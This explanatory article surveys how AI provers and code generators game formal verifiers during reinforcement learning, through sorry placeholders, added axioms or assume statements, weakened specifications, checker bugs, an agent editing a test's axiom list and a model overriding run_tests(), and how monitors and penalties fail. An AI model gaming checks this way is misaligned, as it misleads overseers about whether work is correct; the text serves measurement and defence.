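# How often AI provers and verified-code generators use proof shortcuts under training pressure

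## What counts as a proof shortcut

A proof shortcut is an output that passes automated scoring without proving the claim people had in mind. The scoring relies on formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof that a program or mathematical claim meets a precise written statement. A proof about a program covers every input the statement allows, whereas testing tries only some of them. Few people can write these proofs, and the work is slow. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, notes that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Researchers have therefore trained language models to write the proofs, using the checking software both to score the models and to provide the training signal.

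### What the checkers do

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which a person or a model states a theorem and then writes a proof for the software to check. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem at_least_one (n : Nat) (h : 2 ≤ n) : 1 ≤ n := by
  omega
```

The first line states that any natural number that is at least 2 is also at least 1. The word `by` introduces the proof, here a single tactic called `omega`. Tactics are commands that transform or close the open goals, and `omega` handles simple arithmetic with whole numbers. A hard theorem may need dozens of tactics, and between tactics Lean displays the current hypotheses and remaining goals.

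None of that text reaches the part of Lean that decides whether the proof is valid. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's manual, Lean first translates the text into a much simpler core language, running the tactics along the way. This step, called elaboration, produces a proof term, an explicit object that spells out the whole argument. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so a small program called the kernel finishes by checking the term's type. Tactics can therefore be large, complex and even buggy, because the kernel would reject a bad term built by a tactic such as `omega`.

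Dafny is a programming language whose methods have contracts. A contract consists of preconditions, marked `requires`, which the caller must satisfy, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, which the method must satisfy.

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Dafny converts the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a case in which the contract fails. `Max` has two branches, and the solver finds no such case in either, so the method verifies. To verify a loop, the programmer also supplies an invariant. In one of Tan's examples, a method that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the invariant is that the running sum equals i(i + 1)/2 after i steps, and the solver uses it to complete the proof. Verus takes the same approach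 for Rust, a language for low-level systems code, and the compiler removes its contracts and annotations.

A Lean author supplies the argument, while a Dafny or Verus author mostly supplies hints to a solver, which is much easier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models a formal specification and had them write both the program and its proof. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Tan attributes the gap to the solver's automation.

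### Verifier reward

In reinforcement learning, each output a model produces gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For chat models, the score often comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, and training can find and amplify errors in this reward model. With a verifier reward, the score comes from the checker. In the simplest version, a proof or program that passes earns 1 and anything else earns 0. One of Tan's training runs made roughly 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier, and no human had to label the outputs.

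This is why verifier rewards have a reputation for being impossible to game. *FormalRewardBench*, by Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, describes them as "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, the usual term for raising the reward without doing the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) agrees, because a deterministic checker leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, but allows one exception for outputs that pass verification and are not genuinely correct. This is a big exception because, as Tan explains, when Dafny verifies a file, it shows that the program satisfies the specification in that file, not that the specification matches the one people intended.

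### The kinds of shortcut

Proof languages let people leave gaps on purpose. In Lean, someone can write `sorry` in place of a missing step and keep working on the rest of the proof, because Lean still processes the file and only gives a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom that, according to the Lean manual, can prove anything. If a model splits a hard theorem into three lemmas, proves the two easy ones and writes `sorry` for the third, a scoring script that checks only for error messages will pass it. Dafny similarly has an annotation that turns off verification for a method.

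A model can also get a proof accepted by adding an assumption. In Lean, it may declare a new axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems, points out that once an axiom asserts the theorem, the proof need only cite it. In Dafny and Verus, the model can use the `assume` statement, which the verifier takes as fact from that line on. For example, a model that cannot show that a list index stays in range can assume that it does, and the program verifies. If the assumption is plainly false, the verifier will accept any claim that follows it, because a contradiction implies everything. Bursuc and colleagues use such an assumption as the placeholder in their Verus tasks, so the verifier would accept a file returned unfilled. Partly for this reason, their pipeline runs the checker and also scans each answer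 for known bypass patterns.

A model can also change the specification itself. In the `Max` example above, a model that deletes the second `ensures` line can return |a| + |b| and still pass verification, and one that adds a precondition making a and b equal can return either of them. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), which concerns Verus, reports that editing the specification was the most common way its models cheated. In one example, the model turned every postcondition into a precondition, so the function assumed what it should have proved. The paper detects such edits by comparing each function's specification before and after. Bursuc and colleagues prevent them by pasting the model's code into a template whose specification the model cannot change.

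Neither precaution helps when the model also writes the specification, because there is no original to compare it with. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java function that should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. The model's postcondition covered only lowercase letters, and for those it required only that the result be some capital letter. The verifier accepted this postcondition, and it also accepts one consisting only of the word `true`.

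Some outputs pass because of a bug in the checking software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic named `apply?` could report success although no theorem had gone through the ordinary kernel check, and the usual warning about admitted steps did not appear. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean-writing model, involved this bug. The release note for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July (Lean, 2026), describes a kernel flaw that could let a malicious program running in the same process get a proof of any theorem accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the note, such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The note mentions no trained prover that had used the flaw.

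Finally, a model may be given a specification that is too weak and leave it unchanged. Tan's clearest example is a task called Cowbell Packing, whose formal postcondition requires only that the result be non-negative. A program that returns 0 for every input passes verification, and Tan found constant answers like this among the outputs of a model trained with verifier reward.

### Whether trivial programs count

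Many people would not call the constant 0 a shortcut, because the model met the contract it was given without adding, deleting or disabling anything. Tan concedes that the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". On this view, the fault lies with whoever wrote or translated the specification, for not requiring an actual packing program. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that admitted trivial solutions, which they traced to lossy machine translation and to human authors whose formal specifications did not capture everything in their own descriptions.

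People read a pass rate as the share of problems for which a model can write a correct program, but a program that always returns 0 is no evidence of that, even if it was not a deliberate exploit. Whether such an answer counts as a shortcut also seems to depend on what the model was given. Tan's prompts described each problem in ordinary words alongside the formal contract, so the model had the information to tell that 0 was wrong. Bursuc and colleagues define the basic task without any such description. A model that sees only "the result is non-negative" cannot know that the task was to pack cowbells, so calling its answer a shortcut describes a gap in the benchmark's specification more than the model's behavior.

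The same disagreement appears within Tan's thesis. Its strict test of success requires an output to leave the specification unchanged and avoid forbidden constructs. The constant 0 meets both conditions, but the thesis classifies it as "specification hacking". A rate computed from that test would therefore miss the behaviour that the thesis analyses at greatest length.

It seems best to count trivial programs, but separately from outputs that break a rule, because the fixes are different. Trivial programs call for a stronger postcondition, while rule-breaking outputs call for measures such as banning `sorry` or fixing a bug in Lean. Another of Tan's examples should not be counted at all. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model could get full reward by calling it. Tan groups this with Cowbell Packing, but the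 program returns the right area, so the pass is genuine and the task was just too easy.

Theorems can be underconstrained too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem's hypotheses could not all be true. Any conclusion follows from impossible hypotheses, so a short proof by contradiction solved the problem without any combinatorics.

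### The kernel and the scoring pipeline

Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace a benchmark result through five stages: the informal problem, its translation into a formal statement, the model's proof, the kernel's check, and the number that the researchers report. Even a kernel with no bugs would guarantee only one of the five. The scoring pipeline around the kernel includes the script that assembles the file, the version of Lean, the scan for forbidden constructs and the rule for treating warnings, so two pipelines with the same kernel can give different verdicts on the same proof.

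The Lean manual's section on validating proofs describes increasingly strict checks. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberately misleading ones, and says an ordinary build is not enough to validate either.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Build with no errors or warnings | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, with no `sorry` in the proof itself | `sorry` in a lemma that the proof uses; added axioms |
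| Axiom audit | Which axioms the proof and everything beneath it depend on; three are standard | Code that adds theorems without a kernel check |
| `lean4checker` | The stored proofs pass when the kernel checks them again | Tampered proof files; code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
| `comparator` | The proof, built in a sandbox and checked again outside it, proves the same statement as a trusted copy | A mistake in the trusted copy; a fault in the kernel or the sandbox |

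Whether some techniques count as shortcuts depends on policy. Lean lets a proof run a calculation in compiled code, which is faster but requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the small kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have yielded proofs of false statements. An axiom audit lists a separate axiom for proofs that use compiled code this way. One pipeline may accept them and another reject them without either being wrong about what the kernel did. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems uses `comparator`, which cannot check these proofs.

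The decision about what to call "verified" matters even more with Dafny. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that should return the largest number in a list but has no postcondition. The verifier correctly accepts the method after checking the remaining obligations, such as termination. The mistake is to then count it as a verified solution, as a pipeline might. Vempaty and colleagues propose a stricter gate that requires at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate from a separate specification file. They acknowledge that this gate rejects methods with good postconditions that don't mention one, and accepts methods whose postcondition refers to a named predicate that is always true.

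## How shortcut rates are measured

A team can correctly report a shortcut rate of 2% or 20% from the same outputs, depending on which outputs it counts as shortcuts, what total it divides by, and how it looks for them. Readers need to know all three to interpret a rate.

Tan gives a formal definition for Dafny. A raw pass is an output that Dafny verifies, and a strict success must meet two further conditions:

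```
strict success = raw pass
                 AND specification preserved
                 AND no forbidden constructs

hack rate = P(not a strict success | raw pass)
```

The estimated hack rate is the fraction of raw passes in which the model changes the specification or uses a forbidden construct. The model preserves the specification if it leaves unchanged the method's signature and types, its preconditions and postconditions, and any supplied annotations about termination or the memory the method may access. The forbidden constructs include `assume false` and the annotation that turns verification off.

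The check Tan describes for the first training run is narrower than the formula. It compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring differences in spacing, and searched for escape hatches such as `assume false`. If a model changes an argument's type from `int` to `nat` (a non-negative integer in Dafny), the method no longer has to handle negative numbers, but every `requires` clause stays the same. The formula counts this as a hack, but a comparison of clauses would not detect it. Tan found the constant answers, which the formula doesn't count, by reading logged outputs for five of the 265 validation problems, too few to give a rate.

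### The choice of denominator

The shortcut rate can be measured as a share of attempts or of passes. If a model makes 1,000 attempts, 100 of them pass, and a stricter check shows that 20 of the passes are spurious, the shortcut rate is 2% of attempts and 20% of passes. Dividing by attempts makes weak models look better than they are. A model that gets only 10 passes in 1,000 attempts, all of them spurious, has proved nothing, but its shortcut rate is just 1% of attempts.

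Benchmarks usually report a different figure, the share of problems solved at least once. If the 1,000 attempts were 10 at each of 100 problems, and the 100 passes were spread over 25 of those problems, Pass@10 would be 25%. The effect of the 20 spurious passes on that figure depends on which problems they were on.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
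| Share of raw passes | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Share of solved problems, if all 25 also have a genuine pass | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Share of solved problems, if 10 have only spurious passes | 10 of 25 | 40% |

In the last case the strict Pass@10 is 15%. Calculating the share of solved problems from the other two rates requires knowing which passes belong to which problem.

Vempaty and colleagues had a model write Dafny programs, which they translated into Rust and ran on hidden tests. Of the fully verified programs, 124 failed, which is 11.48% of the 1,080 verified programs and 5.96% of the 2,080 attempts. They note that some of these failures could come from the translation or from mistakes in the tests, so neither figure is purely a shortcut rate.

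The share of raw passes that use shortcuts seems the best default, because it shows how far a pass can be trusted and doesn't fall just because a model fails more often. For a leaderboard, the share of solved problems is more relevant.

### Searching for banned words

The weakest way to detect shortcuts is to search each output for words such as `sorry` or `assume`. The search is fast and easy to write, but it misses gaps that a tactic leaves without any of these words appearing in the file.

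Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how many shortcuts a scan for `sorry` misses. They ran three Lean provers on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, and counted a proof as a pass if it compiled and the scan found no `sorry`. Then they ran an axiom audit on every passing proof. With 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve 18 problems, but 8 of the solutions depended on an admitted step. When a tree search guided the same model, 19 of 44 apparent solutions did. In one proof by induction, the model put `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a useful theorem, at the end of a list of fallbacks. The other tactics failed, `apply?` triggered the bug that hides an admitted step, and the scan found nothing.

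Formatting can also defeat a word search. An answer can open a comment in one block and close it in another, which turns everything in between into a comment, including any specification there, without using a banned word. A script by Bursuc and colleagues guards against this.

Word searches also flag honest work. In Verus, a task may legitimately contain `assume` statements about hardware or libraries, so a simple search would flag every answer to it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) therefore flags only trust markers that the answer adds to the original task, and it ignores comments. *LLM2Cert* (2026) is stricter for Lean and rejects any response containing `sorry`, `admit`, `unsafe`, `import` or a new axiom. An extra `import` line is often harmless, so some of the rejected proofs may be valid. Vamshi and Yang treated `apply?` only as a reason for suspicion. Where a proof with an admitted step contained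 a suspicious construction, they also deleted the construction and confirmed that the proof stopped compiling.

### Comparing the statement and the syntax tree

Another approach is to check that the theorem or contract in the output matches the one in the task. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, requires the main theorem to match exactly and the original definitions and lemmas to appear in the same order. This catches edited theorems, but it also rejects a valid proof if the model swapped two unchanged definitions.

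However, if the comparison covers only the target theorem, the model can still change the code around it. For example, if the goal is to prove that a program's output is `sorted`, the model can redefine `sorted` so that every list qualifies. Tan's list of protected parts doesn't mention the definitions of helper predicates, so it is unclear whether the hack rate would include such changes. Rute (2025) writes on the Lean community's chat forum that inconsistent variables placed before a theorem also make it trivial to prove. He adds that AI has rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far.

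Comparing the whole syntax tree closes many of these gaps. A syntax tree is the structure a parser builds from a file, showing which parts are definitions, theorems, annotations and so on. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 1,003 of 1,024 outputs compiled and 999 passed a comparison of the target theorem, but only 286 passed a syntax-tree check.

*DafnyPro* (2026) uses Dafny's own parser to strip out the annotations that a model added, then checks that the remaining program is identical to the original. *DafnyPro* argues that the improvised checks in earlier work miss corner cases, such as a model changing how a variable is initialised. Its own check also rejects harmless changes, such as reordering two independent assignments.

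A syntax-tree comparison can't detect every false proof, because models must be allowed to add proof code. *TLA-Verus* reports that lynette, a widely used comparison tool for Verus, therefore accepts a new proof block that contains only `admit()`. This is why the paper adds the search for new trust markers.

Vempaty and colleagues propose a gate for Dafny that also works on the syntax tree. In one experiment on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks, 94.7% of verified outputs had no postcondition, and another 3.4% had one that didn't refer to the separate specification file. The gate rejects both groups, but some of the 3.4% may be fine, so a structural rule like this can overcount shortcuts.

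### Axiom audits and kernel checks

An axiom audit checks the finished proof rather than the source text, so it finds admitted steps however the model introduced them. Its errors mostly concern what counts as an axiom. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes a large Lean project in quantum complexity theory, warns that the audit misses assumptions added as explicit hypotheses of a theorem. A model that can't prove B can instead prove "if A, then B" and pass the audit, even if A is the hard part.

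The model must also be unable to change the list of permitted axioms. In the same project, an agent trying to fix a failing test added `sorry` to the test's list of expected axioms. The project's checks detected the change fourteen minutes later. This single incident does not show how often agents do this.

Whether an audit wrongly flags a proof depends partly on which axioms it allows. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) found that 11 of 197 published proofs by the Kimina prover passed under a list that allows axioms relying on Lean's compiler but failed under a stricter one. Depending on the list, a team could report that 0% or 5.6% of these proofs failed.

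Several tools combine an audit with a comparison of the statement and a fresh kernel check. SafeVerify, for example, requires the submitted theorem to have the same name and type in Lean's core language as a trusted copy, so rewording the source text makes no difference. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it doesn't detect certain keywords, including `implemented_by` and `extern`, or code that tampers with files during compilation. It rejects any definition marked `partial`, though a programmer might use that keyword honestly for a function that Lean can't easily show to terminate.

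These tools are strict but still make mistakes, and most of the reported mistakes are false alarms. *AXLE* (2026) ran its own checker, SafeVerify and `comparator` on 1,000 real requests. Its checker and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of the 999 requests where both reached a verdict. They disagreed partly because SafeVerify reported certain automatically generated names as missing. `comparator` took a median of 95.7 seconds per proof and reached a verdict on only 93.8% of requests within the time limit. A team that counted those timeouts as shortcuts would report a shortcut rate of about 6% even if no proof used one.

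*OEIS Open* (2026), which tested models on open conjectures about integer sequences, had the same problem on a smaller scale. SafeVerify rejected two proofs only because it ran out of resources, and `comparator` later verified both. However, `comparator` did not confirm the accepted solutions to five other conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Unless somebody checks the individual cases, a measured rate well below 1% could therefore consist entirely of disagreements between tools.

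### Judging what the statement means

Checking whether a formal statement matches the original claim requires a person or a model to read both. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which presents an audit tool for Lean projects, separates this check from checking whether the proof is complete.

Models are currently much better at finding possible mismatches than at confirming them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected 92 problems with known labels and asked models to check each one for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the real errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. For every 100 flags there were about 26 real errors, of which the model flagged 24 and missed 2. Reporting the raw number of flags as the error rate would therefore overstate the rate almost fourfold. The factor would differ on another set of problems, because the share of correct flags depends on how common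 errors are.

Models did better at the narrower task of judging individual warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote automatic checks for hazards such as division by a number that might be zero, then had a model decide whether something else in the statement ruled out each hazard. The model's review cut the warnings for one benchmark from 427 to 277 without dropping any confirmed fault. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into Lean, uses model reviewers only to sort cases and leaves the decision to a human expert, because the reviewers may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements.

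Human review tends to rely on small samples. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 proved Lean statements meant to capture ordinary maths problems. An automatic classifier labelled 73.6% of them correct and non-trivial, and 2.5% false. One person then checked 45 examples by hand. The statements in this sample that the classifier had labelled false turned out to be true. A bigger problem was a category of true statements about divisors, existence and the like, which made up a third of the total. All six that the annotator checked failed to capture the original problem. One was only the claim that some number greater than 125 equals 129, for a problem whose answer was 129. The paper estimates that about 43% of the proved statements faithfully capture the original problems.

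### When an audit finds nothing

Zero faithful statements out of six doesn't mean that the true share is zero. Suppose each item in a sample independently has probability p of showing some feature. The chance that none of n items shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
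```

By the rule of three, if an audit of 300 proofs finds no shortcuts, the true rate could still be about 1%, and an audit of 30 can only rule out rates above roughly 10%. The approximation is poor for the category with six items. By the exact formula, as many as 39% of the statements in that category could be faithful, which would raise the overall estimate from 43% to about 56%.

The rule of three assumes the items are independent and come from the population of interest. Ten attempts by one model at one problem are not independent, since a trick that works once will probably work again, so counting problems is safer than counting attempts. Changing the population can matter even more. On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems mostly easier than PutnamBench's, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved about 189 with 128 attempts per problem, and Vamshi and Yang found no admitted steps in those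 solutions. By the rule, the rate on similar problems is probably below 1.6%. The same model, with the same number of attempts and the same audit, had a rate of 44% on PutnamBench.

Published proofs are also a selected sample. Yang and colleagues found no `sorry` in 635 released miniF2F proofs from two provers, which would put the upper bound on its rate at about 0.5% if those proofs were a random sample of the provers' passes. But developers choose which proofs to release, often after running their own checks, so any shortcuts those checks caught are already gone. The result is therefore good evidence about the released proofs but weak evidence about how often the models tried shortcuts during training. The bound also covers only admitted steps, not changed or mistranslated statements.

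Many papers describe a safeguard against shortcuts but give no rate. *h1* (2026), on an automated theorem prover, describes compiling the original statement where the prover can't reach it, then using SafeVerify to compare it with the prover's version. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with `comparator`, and *LLM2Cert* and *FATE* list their rules for accepting a proof. These descriptions don't include the number of outputs that passed the ordinary check but failed the strict one, which is needed to calculate a rate. A safeguard also doesn't show that models had attempted the trick it blocks. For example, Bursuc and colleagues wrote their rule against split comments because they anticipated the trick.

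## Why training and repeated sampling favour shortcuts

A shortcut that a prover uses once in a thousand attempts hardly affects its pass rate, and an audit of a few dozen proofs would probably miss it. But training that rewards any proof the checker accepts can make the shortcut common. Sampling many attempts per problem also raises the chance that a rare shortcut is counted as a solution.

### How one spurious pass gets reinforced

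Many teams train provers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of K attempts, the checker scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Tan used groups of eight. Suppose seven of the eight attempts fail, and the eighth passes because the scoring script missed an admitted step. The group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the spurious pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. One of the failures might be an honest proof that was one lemma short, but training penalizes it as much as it penalizes gibberish.

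The size of the boost depends on how many attempts in the group passed:

| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A lone pass gets the largest boost. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which gives a lone pass +0.875 and each failure −0.125, but the ratio stays seven to one. The formula doesn't depend on how the attempt passed. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

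### Why hard problems are the danger

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all eight pass. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group carries any signal is

```
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

With K = 8, this probability is 83% when p is 20%, 57% when p is 10%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. *DRIFT* (2026), which routes training problems by difficulty, treats the signal as reliable when success rates are between 20% and 80%. Real training often falls outside that range. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in one task about 90% of groups contained only failures at the start of training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point.

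Suppose a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but 0.1% of its attempts pass by using a shortcut. Only about one group in 125 has any signal, and the model learns only to use the shortcut, because every pass in those groups comes from it. On a problem that the model solves honestly 30% of the time, about 94% of groups have a signal, and the same shortcut accounts for only one pass in 300.

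A common efficiency measure makes this worse. Tan describes DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, because the model would learn nothing from them. On a problem the model can't solve, the remaining groups are those that contain a shortcut.

Partial credit helps because it gives honest attempts different scores even when none of them passes. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Dafny programs with a reward based on the fraction of proof obligations each attempt met. When writing code and proof together, the model reached a 93.5% verified rate on held-out problems, against 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings. On the easier task of adding proof annotations to correct code, the rates were much closer, at 76.7% and 75.2%.

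Their scoring also ranks a detected shortcut below an honest partial attempt, which scores between 0 and 1. An attempt that assumes what it should have proved scores −2 or lower. If seven honest attempts each score 0.4 and the eighth cheats and scores −2, the advantages from the earlier example change sign, with the cheat getting −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The penalty works only for shortcuts that the audit detects.

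### A simple selection model

To see how quickly a rare shortcut could spread, here is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a real prover. Suppose that on each attempt the model either works honestly, and passes with some fixed probability, or uses a shortcut that always passes. The odds of a shortcut are the share of shortcut attempts divided by the share of honest ones. Each training step multiplies these odds by a constant factor:

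```
new odds = old odds × exp(η × (shortcut success rate − honest success rate))
```

The number η sets the speed of learning. In an example with η = 0.2, shortcuts start at 0.1% of attempts and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The gap is 0.7, so the odds of a shortcut are multiplied by exp(0.14) at each step, an increase of about 15%, and double about every five steps. Shortcuts make up half of all attempts once the odds have grown 999-fold, which takes ln(999) / 0.14, or about 50 steps. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the gap is only 0.1 and the same growth takes about 345 steps.

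| Training step | Shortcut share of attempts, honest success 30% | Shortcut share of attempts, honest success 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| 40 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 82% | 0.3% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 345 | over 99.9% | 50% |

In this model, making the shortcut 100 times rarer at the start, at 0.001%, delays its takeover by only 33 steps when honest success is 30%. An early audit also gives little protection. At step 10, shortcuts are 0.4% of attempts and 1.3% of passes, so an audit of 30 passes would find none about two times in three.

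### What the model leaves out

The biggest simplification is that honest success never improves. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), derived an equation without that restriction. It sorts outputs into correct passes (C), spurious passes (H) and failures (F), and gives the rate at which spurious passes gain on correct ones:

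```
d/dt log(H/C) = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_C)·(s_C − s_F) + q |s_H − s_C|² ]
```

Here p is the pass rate, q is the share of passes that are spurious, and each s is the direction of parameter change that makes that kind of output more likely. The first term in the brackets is positive if training the model towards correct outputs and away from failures also makes shortcuts more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so it reinforces shortcuts more strongly when they already account for more of the passes.

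In the simplest case, a model has a separate parameter for each kind of output. The expression in brackets then reduces to 2q − 1, so shortcuts become more common relative to correct answers only where they already make up more than half of the passes. A shortcut behind one pass in 300 would become rarer relative to correct answers, whereas under the selection model it takes over in 50 steps. The results differ because the selection model assumes that a prover can't get better at solving problems honestly. A real prover can, but it uses the same parameters for every problem, so a shortcut it learns on impossible problems may carry over to easy ones.

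Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They had first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were shortcuts, so the experiment shows an already common shortcut taking over rather than a rare one spreading. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the final answers were correct. They also prove that the ordinary training record cannot guarantee that spurious passes are detected, because the checker's verdicts would be the same whether or not the passes were spurious.

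The selection model also leaves out chance. Tan's training batches had 128 attempts each, and a shortcut that appears in 0.1% of attempts is absent from 88% of batches that size. GRPO can't reinforce an output that never appears, so early growth would come in jumps, and some shortcuts might die out first. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a checker for arithmetic answers and found that some shortcuts do die out. When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. Phrases that were rare and usually appeared in wrong answers mostly faded during training. With an accurate checker, the success rate in this task rose from about 20% to about 90%, so the gap that favours a shortcut was probably closing before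 the rare phrases could spread.

Common phrases harmed training much more. With "python" as the trigger, the model learned to write code and make up its output, and its accuracy fell to near zero. With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to valid reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a normal run. The checker's initial error rate predicted results poorly: a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer started with fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

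Finally, training can teach a shortcut only if the model can repeat it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat checker errors as random, with a fixed chance of accepting any wrong answer and a fixed chance of rejecting any right one. If both chances are 10%, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. This slows learning, but the model has no shortcut to learn because the errors are random. An admitted step that the scoring script misses works every time, so the model can learn to use it.

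*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a preregistered experiment on Python problems, provides the best evidence that shortcuts do not always spread. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, using either the original tests, which average about three per problem and let some wrong programs through, or a set of about a hundred extra tests. Over 400 steps with the original tests, the rate of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. In the main family, scores on held-out problems ended only 0.2 points lower than with the extra tests. The wrong programs also appeared in samples from the untrained models. In the largest category, all 55 that Zhang examined were different and looked like genuine mistakes, so training had no single behaviour to reinforce. Zhang does not extend these findings to larger models or longer training.

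Proof shortcuts vary in how widely they apply. Ending every proof with `apply?` works on many theorems under a buggy version of Lean, while returning a constant works only on underconstrained specifications.

### A controlled experiment with a repeatable shortcut

A Python testbed shows how far a repeatable shortcut can spread. Researchers gave Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. The scoring code called a function named `run_tests()`, and a deliberate loophole let the model replace that function with its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

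Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, and the model began hacking regularly after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to the test problems were hacks. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the test function, so about 93% of answers replaced it. An otherwise identical run without the loophole ended at about 0%, so the loophole caused the behaviour.

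The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems. With that honest success rate and η = 0.2, the selection model predicts that hacks would reach half of all attempts after about 44 steps, roughly half the time the trained model took to start hacking. That is fairly close for such a crude prediction, though conditions were ideal for a shortcut because the same few lines worked on every problem.

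The team then tried two defences, each relying on a monitor that flags hacks. A penalty lowers the reward for a flagged answer, while screening drops the answer from the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty held hacking at about 0% and screening held it at 0.9%. Screening does not discourage the trick, and answers that replaced the test function but were also correct still earned their reward, so the behaviour persisted.

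With imperfect monitors, most runs either stayed clean or broke out to hacking rates of 40–60%. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The penalty run used a monitor that was right 90% of the time, and simple arithmetic explains its failure. A correct answer earned 3 points and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The penalty took away the 3 points, so a hack earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't:

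```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
```

An ordinary wrong answer scored 0.5, so hacking still scored higher on average than failing honestly. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered a hack's average score to −0.1, but larger penalties also do more harm when the monitor wrongly flags an honest answer.

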